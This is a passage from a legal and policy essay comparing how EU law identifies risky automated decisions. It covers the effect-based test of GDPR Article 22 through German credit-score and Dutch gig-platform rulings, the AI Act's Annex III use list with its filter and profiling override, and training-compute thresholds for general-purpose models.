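On these figures, a supplier with 60 applications a month would need only 30 hours to review them, and would find it much harder to show that automation was necessary. A refusal would affect the customer just as much. The size of the business can therefore determine whether the automation is lawful, but not whether Article 22 applies, which depends on the effect on the customer.

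In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings and had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) notes that the company accepted the fine, which was considerably reduced because it had worked hard to improve its procedures. The case therefore produced no argument about where the threshold lies. The authority fined the company for the missing explanations, which a company can owe even when one of the exceptions allows it to automate.

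### German courts after SCHUFA

The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a lender drew strongly on a score. German courts soon disagreed about how an applicant could prove this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review on a German legal blog, describes the disagreement.

Several courts of first instance were generous to consumers. In May 2024 the Leipzig Regional Court held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and passing on the claimant's score. The Bamberg court inferred decisive influence from letters from banks and the fact that companies pay for scores, and awarded 1,000 euros in damages. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, because in highly automated mass lending a negative score almost always leads to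 a refusal. The claimant there had also produced evidence of specific refusals, and received 3,000 euros for several violations.

The higher courts required proof about the individual decision. *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order from the appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg), rejects the Leipzig approach and holds that a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the appeal court in Munich (OLG München) likewise refused an injunction to a claimant who had not shown a decision that rested decisively on the score. PayTechLaw reports that these courts noted that German law also requires lenders to consider factors besides the score, such as income and assets.

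The higher courts read the CJEU's ruling more accurately, since it tied its answer to lenders that actually rely on the score. But they asked applicants for evidence that only the bank has. An applicant with a refusal letter and a low score can guess what happened, but can't see the bank's internal rules.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in four cases from Dresden in which the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already given them their stored data, the scores it had sent out in the previous twelve months and tables of the types of data used. The Dresden appeal court had ordered SCHUFA to reveal much more about the weighting. The federal judges partly overturned those rulings and sent the cases back.

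Their decision has two parts, which Hubrig (2026) explains and criticises in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. A person can demand the fuller explanation only after a score has had a real consequence for a contract. But if a company refuses a contract soon after SCHUFA sends it a score, the courts will presume that the score was the reason, so the applicant no longer has to obtain the company's internal papers. This resembles the presumption in Bayreuth, but requires an actual refusal soon after the score.

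Hubrig welcomes the presumption but calls the first part a fatal step, because people can look inside the system only once it has harmed them. She has a point about prevention, since someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year would like to know now that moving house will lower her score. Yet the limit follows from *SCHUFA*. If a score becomes a decision only when somebody draws strongly on it, a score that nobody has used isn't yet a decision. The future applicant can still ask for the data SCHUFA holds about her and correct any mistakes.

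A company in Austria argued the opposing case in its appeal to the country's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It asked whether the right to an explanation must concern a specific decision, or whether it is enough to have "somehow, somewhere, sometime" perhaps contributed to one.

### Which effects passed and which failed

Mike describes a few older decisions. In 2019 Finland's authority applied Article 22 to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age. In 2021 the Portuguese authority considered exam software that scored how likely each student was to have cheated. Professors were to make the final decision, but the university had given them no guidance on interpreting the scores, and the authority expected them to usually confirm the software's result. By contrast, Spain's authority found that Article 22 did not apply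 to Caixabank's customer profiles or to moderation on the dating app Grindr, because employees exercised their own judgement, not because of the size of the effect.

| Effect on the person | Who decided | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused after a low credit score | CJEU, 2023 | Passed | The lender drew strongly on the score |
| Energy contract refused within a minute | Datenschutzbehörde, 2025 | Passed | The replacement cost more, and energy is a basic need |
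| Credit card refused | HmbBfDI, 2025 | Passed | The company accepted the fine |
| Credit refused because of age | Finnish authority, 2019 | Passed | An automatic rule excluded the applicant |
| Driver's account terminated | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Passed | Drivers lost their livelihood |
| Rides allocated and fares set by software | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Passed | Both affect earnings |
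| Fraud score used in distributing work | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Passed | The score influences access to work |
| Automatic penalties for drivers | Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Passed | They changed contractual rights |
| Couriers' access to peak-hour shifts | Italian authority, 2021 | Passed | The pattern shaped earnings |
| Account on X made harder to find | Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | Passed | The user needed it professionally |
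| Temporary suspension after a fraud alert | Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Failed | The suspension was reversible |
| Single rides not allocated | Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Failed, then overturned | The effect was short-term |
| Low credit score without a proven link to a refusal | Appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich, 2025 | Failed | Claimants had not shown the score's influence |

Only two of these effects failed to qualify as significant because they were too small or too brief, and the Court of Appeal reversed one of those results. But people seldom go to court over an effect that hardly bothers them, so the cases provide little evidence of whether the threshold is low. In many of them, the claimant also wanted only information. A judge who finds a significant effect in such a case orders the company to explain itself, which is a much smaller burden than stopping the automation.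 The same judge might hesitate if the finding meant that Uber could no longer allocate rides by software.

### Passed over or marked down

Mike distinguishes two kinds of output. In "transactional non-selection", a system doesn't give someone a particular opportunity on one occasion, such as a ride or a delivery slot, but her standing and her chances next time are unaffected. In "positional assessment", the system flags, downranks or otherwise assesses her in a way that shapes her later opportunities. Mike argues that an output crosses the threshold when it is a positional assessment that the person can't readily reverse and that determines access to something substantial, such as income, credit or a public benefit.

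The idea fits several cases well. A courier's Deliveroo ranking carried over from one week to the next. X's restriction reduced the reach of everything Mekić posted while it lasted. A temporary suspension also counts against the driver, but Mike can explain why it did not count as a significant effect, since it was reversible. A company can also apply his test in advance by checking whether the system keeps a judgement about the person and uses it again.

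It fits the Amsterdam appeal much less well. Mike's main example of an effect that does not count, taken from the District Court's 2021 ruling, is Uber giving a single ride to another driver. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that ride allocation does have a significant effect. It held the same for pricing, although a fare can be low without the system having judged the driver.

A single high-stakes refusal is also a problem for the distinction. A lender might automatically refuse a mortgage and delete the file the same evening. The applicant can apply again next month and the lender will have no record of the first application, so this seems to be non-selection by Mike's definition. Yet the GDPR preamble gives automatic credit refusal as an example of a significant effect. Mike could reply that lenders usually rely on a credit score, which is a lasting judgement about the person. That reply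 works for SCHUFA and KSV1870, but not for a lender that uses only the income figure on the form.

The distinction is more useful for repeated, low-value transactions on ride, delivery and freelance platforms, the setting for which Mike mainly develops it. There, a lasting mark against someone is a good sign that the effect is serious. The effect may also be serious without such a mark, if the single opportunity was large or the same person repeatedly suffers small losses.

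### When small steps add up

Mike also argues that a series of automated steps can together have a significant effect even when no single step does. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by splitting one significant decision into many minor ones.

Some arithmetic shows when losses of this kind accumulate. Suppose a driver competes for $n$ rides, normally wins a share $p$ of them, and makes a profit of $v$ on each. If the software lowers her share by $t$, then

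$$\text{expected loss} = n \times t \times v, \qquad \text{ordinary luck} \approx v\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$$

where "ordinary luck" is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which chance alone moves her earnings. Let her normal share be 50%, her profit 10 euros a ride, and the software's tilt 3 percentage points. In a week with 80 rides on offer the tilt costs her 24 euros, while luck moves her earnings by about 45, so she won't notice anything. Over a year with 4,000 rides she loses 1,200 euros and luck accounts for only about 316. The loss is now serious, and her records would show it fairly clearly.

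If the software did not consistently favour some drivers, the rides a driver missed would mostly cancel out against the rides she won. Her losses add up only when the software consistently disadvantages her. It often does so because it has marked her down, so Mike's two arguments often apply to the same cases. They lead to different results when the disadvantage has nothing to do with a judgement about her, for example because she lives at the edge of the city. The allocations would then fall within Article 22 under his argument about accumulation but outside it under his distinction, a conflict he does not resolve.

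Decisions by courts and regulators give some support to counting accumulated effects, but less than Mike suggests. The Deliveroo decision is the best example, because the Italian authority looked at the pattern of shifts. The data protection authorities' example of repeated advertisements for high-interest loans also supports the idea. Some of his other cases provide weaker support. He cites an Austrian employment service that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The Austrian authority found this unlawful, but a court overturned its decision because the service had a statutory basis in the public interest. That outcome neither confirms nor refutes the point about accumulated effects. He also cites an Italian ruling on an algorithm for assigning teachers to schools, but it rested on administrative law, not directly on the GDPR.

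Mike acknowledges that evidence is the main obstacle for claimants. The driver in the example needs a year of records, and she also needs to know how many rides the software offered to others, which only the company can tell her. The right to human intervention is also hard to apply here, because nobody can sensibly review 4,000 ride allocations one by one. A reviewer would have to examine the rule or ranking that produced them, which is a reasonable request but stretches the wording of Article 22.

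### What remains undecided

The CJEU has not yet said how small an effect can be and still count as significant. *SCHUFA* concerned refused loans, which the GDPR's preamble already mentions, and the question did not arise in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The court also has not ruled on whether accumulated effects count, so a court in another member state can still follow the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 approach and dismiss ride allocation as too short-term.

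In Germany, the lower courts must now apply the new presumption and decide how soon after the score a refusal must come, and how SCHUFA can rebut the presumption when it is the bank that knows the reason for the refusal. A new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026 and may make some of this less important. According to PayTechLaw, the German legislature designed it to authorise scoring under the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law permits. If the provision is valid, SCHUFA can lawfully make decisions within the meaning of Article 22, provided that it meets the conditions. Whether the provision satisfies EU law is an open question, and the CJEU had already recorded the Wiesbaden court's serious doubts about its predecessor.

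A Bulgarian case raises the question of whether an ordinary bill can be an automated decision. The phone company Yettel sued a customer who had not paid, and he objected that it had calculated the charges automatically. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the CJEU, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The first question, published in EUR-Lex's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether Article 86(1) of the AI Act entitles a consumer to know how the company generated the invoices and which parameters it used. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

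The court may be able to answer without addressing the GDPR's threshold, since Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems the Act lists, and phone billing is not among them. The GDPR question would be harder because Article 22, as written, does not require a legal effect to be large. If billing someone has a legal effect because it asserts a debt, a wrong charge of two euros could fall under Article 22, even though a week of missed rides worth far more might not.

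## The case for listing high-risk uses in law

Supporters of a use list want lawmakers to name in advance the purposes for which AI needs safeguards. If the list includes recruitment, a company that builds software to rank job applicants can learn its duties before it sells the product. Product safety law already works like this. A lift manufacturer, for example, has to show that its lift is safe before anyone rides in it.

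The German credit cases support the case for listing high-risk uses in law, because applicants lost for lack of evidence that only the bank had. Other people never discover that they have anything to complain about. If software shows a job advertisement mainly to men, women who would have applied never learn that the job existed. A duty on the software's developer can still protect them.

Having the developer check and fix a widely sold product once is also cheaper than having every buyer check it. Suppose a developer spends 300,000 euros testing its ranking tool for errors and bias, and 400 employers each use the tool on 500 applicants. The testing costs 1.50 euros per applicant. If every employer had to run its own tests, even at a tenth of the price, the total would be 12 million euros, or 60 euros per applicant. Most employers would also test the tool badly, because they have no access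 to the data behind it.

The European Commission notes that a high-risk classification also has the same effect in every member state. By contrast, courts in Leipzig and Nuremberg, both in Germany, disagreed when they applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the same credit agency.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must show that it has done all this.

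Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category, which the European Commission summarises on its web page about the draft guidelines. The first is based on product safety law. It applies if a system is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by a third party. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger would probably be a safety component, while software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device.

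In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not count. A program that shortens waiting times for a lift by predicting where it will be called next would therefore normally fall outside the category. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its provider intended. The amendment also leaves out products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

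The other route is Annex III, the use list proper. It has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within them are 25 entries that describe particular uses. What counts is the purpose the provider intends, and the provider must assess this before the system goes on the market, even if nobody has used it yet. (A general-purpose assistant with no single purpose is harder to place.)

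### What an entry covers

A system is on the list only if its purpose matches an entry, and falling under an area heading is not enough. Lending belongs to the area of essential services, but a chatbot that explains the terms on a loan form is not high-risk, because no entry in that area describes it. The European Commission treats the entries as exhaustive unless it formally amends them.

The credit entry, point 5(b), covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) or establish their credit scores. It does not cover a system that judges a company from its balance sheet. On the Commission's reading, it also excludes the assessment of an owner who personally backs her company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, yet it also thinks that scoring the owner of an unincorporated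 business does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data. That distinction is hard to defend for a self-employed plumber, who is usually liable for his business debts with his own savings.

Other boundaries depend on how a bank arranges its software. A system that only sets interest rates is outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit assessment from elsewhere. If one integrated system both assesses borrowers and prices their loans, it is high-risk. A tool whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is also outside point 5(b), even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment. Yet an applicant may lose a loan because the tool flags a genuine payslip as a forgery, just as they may lose it because of a bad credit score.

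Health insurance is the most troubling example. Point 5(c) covers systems that assess risk or set premiums for health and life insurance, but the Commission excludes systems that decide whether a claim is valid or how much to pay on it. A private insurer's software is therefore high-risk if it is used to price a woman's policy, but not if it is used to reject her claim for an operation. Motor and home insurance are not on the list.

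Supporters of a list accept gaps like these in return for knowing which uses it covers. They can add that the EU does not rely on the list alone, since Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect the patient if the insurer automated the refusal. That is a decent reply, but it depends on the effect-based test to cover people the list leaves out.

Point 4(a), the recruitment entry, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, particularly those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission draws fine distinctions within this area, and the table shows how the draft guidelines classify a range of tools.

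| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Ranks self-employed workers for customers of an online platform | High-risk | It shapes access to future work |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk | It affects who learns of the vacancy |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Listed but exempt | It confirms a fact, and staff follow up any problem |
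| Schedules interviews | Listed but exempt | It handles logistics only |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not listed | It does not recruit or select anyone |
| Helps a candidate improve her own CV | Not listed | The candidate controls it |

The tool for candidates compares a CV with a job description and recommends changes. An employer's screening tool may make the same comparison with the same model, but it is high-risk because the test is based on a system's purpose. The employer's tool can exclude hundreds of people who never chose to use it, while a candidate can ignore bad advice.

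The category includes an app for finding a plumber, which few people would guess. The Commission's reason is that the app's ranking may determine whether a self-employed worker earns a living. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's ride allocation had a significant effect for the same reason.

### The four conditions of the filter

Read literally, Annex III would cover a program that emails applicants to acknowledge their applications. Article 6(3) therefore exempts narrow or preparatory work, an exemption known as the filter. On the European Commission's online help page, the filter comes after the two routes, so a provider considers it only after finding its system in Annex III. Safety components and other systems that enter through Annex I cannot use it.

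A system needs to meet only one of the filter's four conditions, all of which rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence a decision. Under recital 53 of the Act's preamble, such a system has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. The European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and with this idea in mind, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling an influential system "procedural".

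One exemption from the high-risk category is for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is a tool for visa files that scans documents, sorts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The tool loses the exemption if it hides documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful", because a busy official may never open the less useful ones. In recruitment, a program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. If the program chooses the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements help determine who can apply.

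**Improving the result of a finished human activity.** Software qualifies if it points out contradictions in a decision an official has already written, or links each conclusion to the evidence. It does not qualify if it proposes a substantially different decision. The Commission adds that the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. That is hard to reconcile with its own example of software that flags errors. If the software flags that an official has counted a claimant's income twice, and the official corrects the sum, the claimant gets more money. A provider could argue that the official made the change. But error-checking software would have little value if it never affected anyone's position, so the final guidelines ought to address this.

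**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Recital 53 gives the example of software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The software may be used only after the teacher has finished grading. It may compare her marks with earlier ones but not propose new marks. A person can then change a mark after properly reviewing it with the original evidence. This condition allows software more influence than the other conditions do, because its output may prompt someone to reopen a decision.

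A system that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim performs a preparatory task because it does not analyse the claimant's case, whereas one that recommends granting or refusing the claim does not. The recital's examples of preparatory tasks are indexing, searching, processing and linking files.

These descriptions overlap, and even the Commission confuses them. The draft describes a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task, but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Although the tool is exempt either way, its provider has to record which condition it relies on, and a small company could find that choice difficult.

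### Why profiling overrides the filter

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The Commission's examples of what a system might evaluate include a person's work performance, economic situation, health, reliability and behaviour.

Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily amount to profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. A customs system that estimates from the route and packaging whether a shipment breaks the rules is not profiling either, since it evaluates goods. An employer might also use software to check whether recruiters have departed from company policy. The provider can use the filter if the software works only on anonymised records of past decisions, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That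 counts as profiling even though the recruiters are not the people applying for the job.

The override applies to many of the systems used in credit and recruitment. A credit score assesses someone's reliability as a borrower, and a ranking of candidates assesses their likely performance. The systems that people worry about most in these fields will usually profile someone, so the filter applies mainly to schedulers, file converters and other clerical tools.

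The override also limits how broadly a provider can interpret "preparatory". Like the lender's summariser, a recruitment tool loses the exemption if it writes even one line about how dependable a candidate seems, and nobody has to measure how independently the recruiter decides.

### Why adding a human reviewer does not help

Any human check that a provider requires leaves a high-risk system in that category, just as the clerk's signature did for the lender's credit-scoring system. The Commission reasons that Annex III classifies systems by purpose, which a reviewer does not change. For example, software that ranks job candidates has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reads the ranking.

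Article 14 of the Act supports this reading because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight were enough to take a system out of that category, a provider could avoid all the other duties, including those on accuracy and data, by complying with Article 14.

Human involvement can still be evidence of what task the system performs. The provider of a legal search tool can point out that an official reads the claim, applies the law and reaches her own conclusion, which suggests that the search was only preparatory. The provider of a ranking tool cannot make the same argument, as the Commission's example of background checks on job applicants shows. An employer that receives thousands of applications may reject everyone the software marks "high risk" before a caseworker opens any files, even though the official procedure includes human review.

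Listing high-risk uses has an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, under which much can depend on what a clerk did with a file. The provider of a system listed by its use doesn't need to know how conscientious its customers' clerks will be. The drawback is that a lender whose staff check every application thoroughly gets no relief for it, because its credit-scoring system has the same classification as that of a lender whose staff check nothing.

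### Who checks the provider's answer

The provider assesses whether the filter applies to its own system, without needing an authority's prior approval, and must document the result before putting the system on the market. According to the Commission, the documentation should cover the system's purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition exempts it and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The high-risk duties then do not apply to the provider or to the organisations that use the system.

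The European Commission's online copy of *Article 80* sets out the procedure for when an authority disagrees with a provider's classification. If a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. Providers face a fine if they miss the deadline or if they misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

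Article 80 treats an honest mistake differently from evasion. A company that corrects its mistake may not be fined, which seems fair while the rules are this new. But authorities will find it hard to prove why a company chose the wrong category. A thin but plausible assessment on file may be enough for a company that evaded the rules to claim it made an honest mistake.

Article 99 generally limits fines for breaches of a provider's duties to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. In 2026 the European Union extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size category up. This cut the maximum fine for a company with 500 employees and a turnover of 100 million euros from 15 million euros to 3 million.

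Registration is supposed to help the authorities find doubtful cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing it for exempted systems. The Council and the Parliament kept it but shortened the form, and the amendment's preamble calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. A provider must still give the system's purpose and the condition it relies on for the exemption, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system.

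The reasons were the most useful part for anyone outside the company. The category "preparatory task" is much less informative than a sentence explaining why a tool that summarises job applications does not evaluate the applicants. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a journalist, a trade union or a rejected applicant will see only the category. An employer choosing between products will learn little from the database check that the Commission recommends.

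### How the filter entered the law

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, classified every system whose intended use was on the list as high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* compares that text with the later versions from the Council and the Parliament, both of which allowed some systems with listed uses to avoid that classification.

In December 2022 the member states proposed to exempt a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. In June 2023 the Parliament chose a broader test, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which could object within three months.

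The negotiators spent the autumn of 2023 turning these ideas into specific conditions. In September more than a hundred civil society groups called on them to drop the filter and return to the 2021 approach. In October Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news site Euractiv that the Parliament's legal service had criticised the draft conditions. The lawyers warned that letting developers decide whether their systems were high-risk would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the Act's aim of controlling harmful systems. They were also concerned about equal treatment, since similar systems could be classified differently.

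Those who wanted a filter replied that an unfiltered list would catch trivial tools, and the Commission's later examples support this. Tools that schedule interviews, send acknowledgement emails or read CVs into a database all fall within the recruitment entry. Without the filter, many small products like these would need the full set of high-risk safeguards, even though they could hardly hurt anyone.

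That reply shows why the law needs an exemption, but not why the provider should apply it. The Parliament's notification scheme would have exempted the schedulers too. Its weakness was the authority's workload. Suppose providers in one country notified 3,000 systems a year, most of them scheduling tools, and an official needed two working days for each. The authority would need about 27 full-time staff for this task alone.

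The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act was published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. It includes the four conditions, the profiling override and a registration requirement, but it doesn't require advance notification. This only partly addresses the legal service's objection. The override stops providers from deciding for themselves how to classify many of the most dangerous systems. For the rest, two providers with similar products can still classify them differently until an authority notices.

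### Whether companies can classify their systems

A list is supposed to let companies know their duties in advance, so they need to be able to tell whether their systems are on it. The best-known test of this is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which was done before the filter was finalised. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German research organisation, assessed 106 AI systems used in business functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk but could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

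In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues worked with experts in law and computer science to apply the 2021 proposal for the Act to German AI products and projects. They found that the Act would regulate only about 30% of the systems, but that it was often unclear whether a given provision applied.

In a 2022 survey of 113 AI start-ups by appliedAI and several European AI associations, a third thought their systems would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5 to 15%. Start-ups may work in riskier fields than the average developer, and some probably misread the proposal, so the gap does not show which estimate was right.

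These figures give some reason to doubt that a list provides certainty, but they are old, and the 2023 sample was not a random selection of the systems companies use. They also show only that one team found the wording too unclear to decide about 40% of systems, not whether different companies would reach the same answers. Testing that would mean giving the same systems to many companies separately and comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have done this with the final Act and the draft guidelines, which settle some of the doubtful cases in employment.

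The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). It did not publish a draft until 19 May, when it asked for comments by 23 June. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December.

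Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. A provider that disagrees with an example can still contest it, but in practice it would need a well-documented reason and some willingness to litigate.

### Later dates and older systems

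The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because companies still lacked technical standards showing how to comply. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

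The list was therefore ready well before the safeguards. In 2024, a developer of recruitment software could read that its product would be high-risk but could not find an agreed method for showing that the product was accurate enough. The filter and its registration duty also start in December 2027, so all the examples in the draft guidelines are still predictions about how authorities will treat real systems.

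Because companies had complained of overlapping requirements, the amendment also moved the EU's machinery law to Section B of Annex I, which covers products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own sector's rules. AI safety components in machines can still be high-risk, but the Commission must now write the corresponding safeguards into the machinery law, and manufacturers will follow those instead of most of the Act. The safeguards must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in Annex I, the Commission can also lift particular AI Act duties where sector rules already protect people equally well.

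The clause on older systems may matter more for people who apply for jobs and loans. The high-risk rules cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold even one copy by then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

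A provider could therefore sell its first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell the unchanged product to another private employer in 2031, with no duty to meet the high-risk requirements. Applicants in 2031 would get none of the advance protection that is the main argument for a list. Few AI products stay unchanged for four years, so the exemption may expire quickly for most. But the clause gives providers a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities count retraining a model on new data as a significant change.

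## The case for a training-compute threshold

A use list works when software has a specific purpose, but a general-purpose model has many possible uses. A model that summarises a lender's files could also help a stranger look for weak points in the lender's network. Supporters of a training-compute threshold would therefore classify a model by how much computation was used to train it, whatever its intended use.

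In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a very crude sign of danger, but think it is the best available way to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues, mostly at the Institute for Law & AI, likewise want a compute threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The two papers are not quite independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both.

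### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models, a short formula gives the training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

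Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 that American laws use.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models $N$ counts only that fraction. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and trains on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. These two examples are close to real models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total, 671 billion, but training it took about an eleventh as much computation.

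An inspector can also calculate the same total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the run would take about 13 weeks. An inspector who has both the model's dimensions and the record of chip use can compare the totals calculated from each.

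### What recommends compute

The link between compute and capability is based on scaling laws. As developers use more compute to train a model, its loss (its error in predicting text) falls predictably, and lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks. More people will also rely on a more capable model, so its failures matter more.

A developer can estimate compute before training, and Heim and Koessler give security as an example of why this helps. A thief could copy a model during training, before anyone has tested what it can do, so a duty to guard it that began only after testing might come too late.

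Outsiders can check how much compute went into training a model without learning much about the model itself. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and doesn't need to see the training data or the model's design. This works less well for a developer such as Google that trains on its own machines, because the company being checked then holds the records.

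The cost of compute keeps small developers below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming low chip rental prices and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. If a thorough set of safety tests costs $1 million, it would add about 1.4% to the chip bill for a run of 10^26 operations, but it would be 14 times the chip bill for a university group that trains a model with 10^23.

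### A reason to look more closely

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as training compute should trigger only duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, while a precise measure can justify expensive ones. They would therefore use compute to decide which developers must notify a regulator, test their models and assess the risks, and then use the test results to decide which further safeguards a model needs. They accept a few precautions based on compute alone, such as security during training, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

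Other fields use the same two steps. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society. Regulators use the number of users to decide which platforms need checking, not to judge whether they are harmful.

They also want most AI rules not to depend on compute. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so it should be covered by a list of high-risk uses like Annex III of the EU AI Act. Copyright problems can arise with a model of any size.

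Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published after California's governor vetoed a compute-based bill in 2024, argues that critics who would rather measure dangerous abilities directly still have to decide which models to test. If every model must be tested, start-ups will pay for thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and that testing costs 500,000 euros per model. Testing the 20 costs 10 million euros, and testing all 1,000 costs 500 million. If five models are dangerous and four of those are above the threshold, testing every model costs an extra 490 million euros and finds one more dangerous model. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm the model could do. It would be far too much to spend on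 most products, but it might be worth it for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Even then, a regulator should first try a lower threshold. If the fifth dangerous model is among the 100 largest, testing those 100 would find it for a total of 50 million euros.

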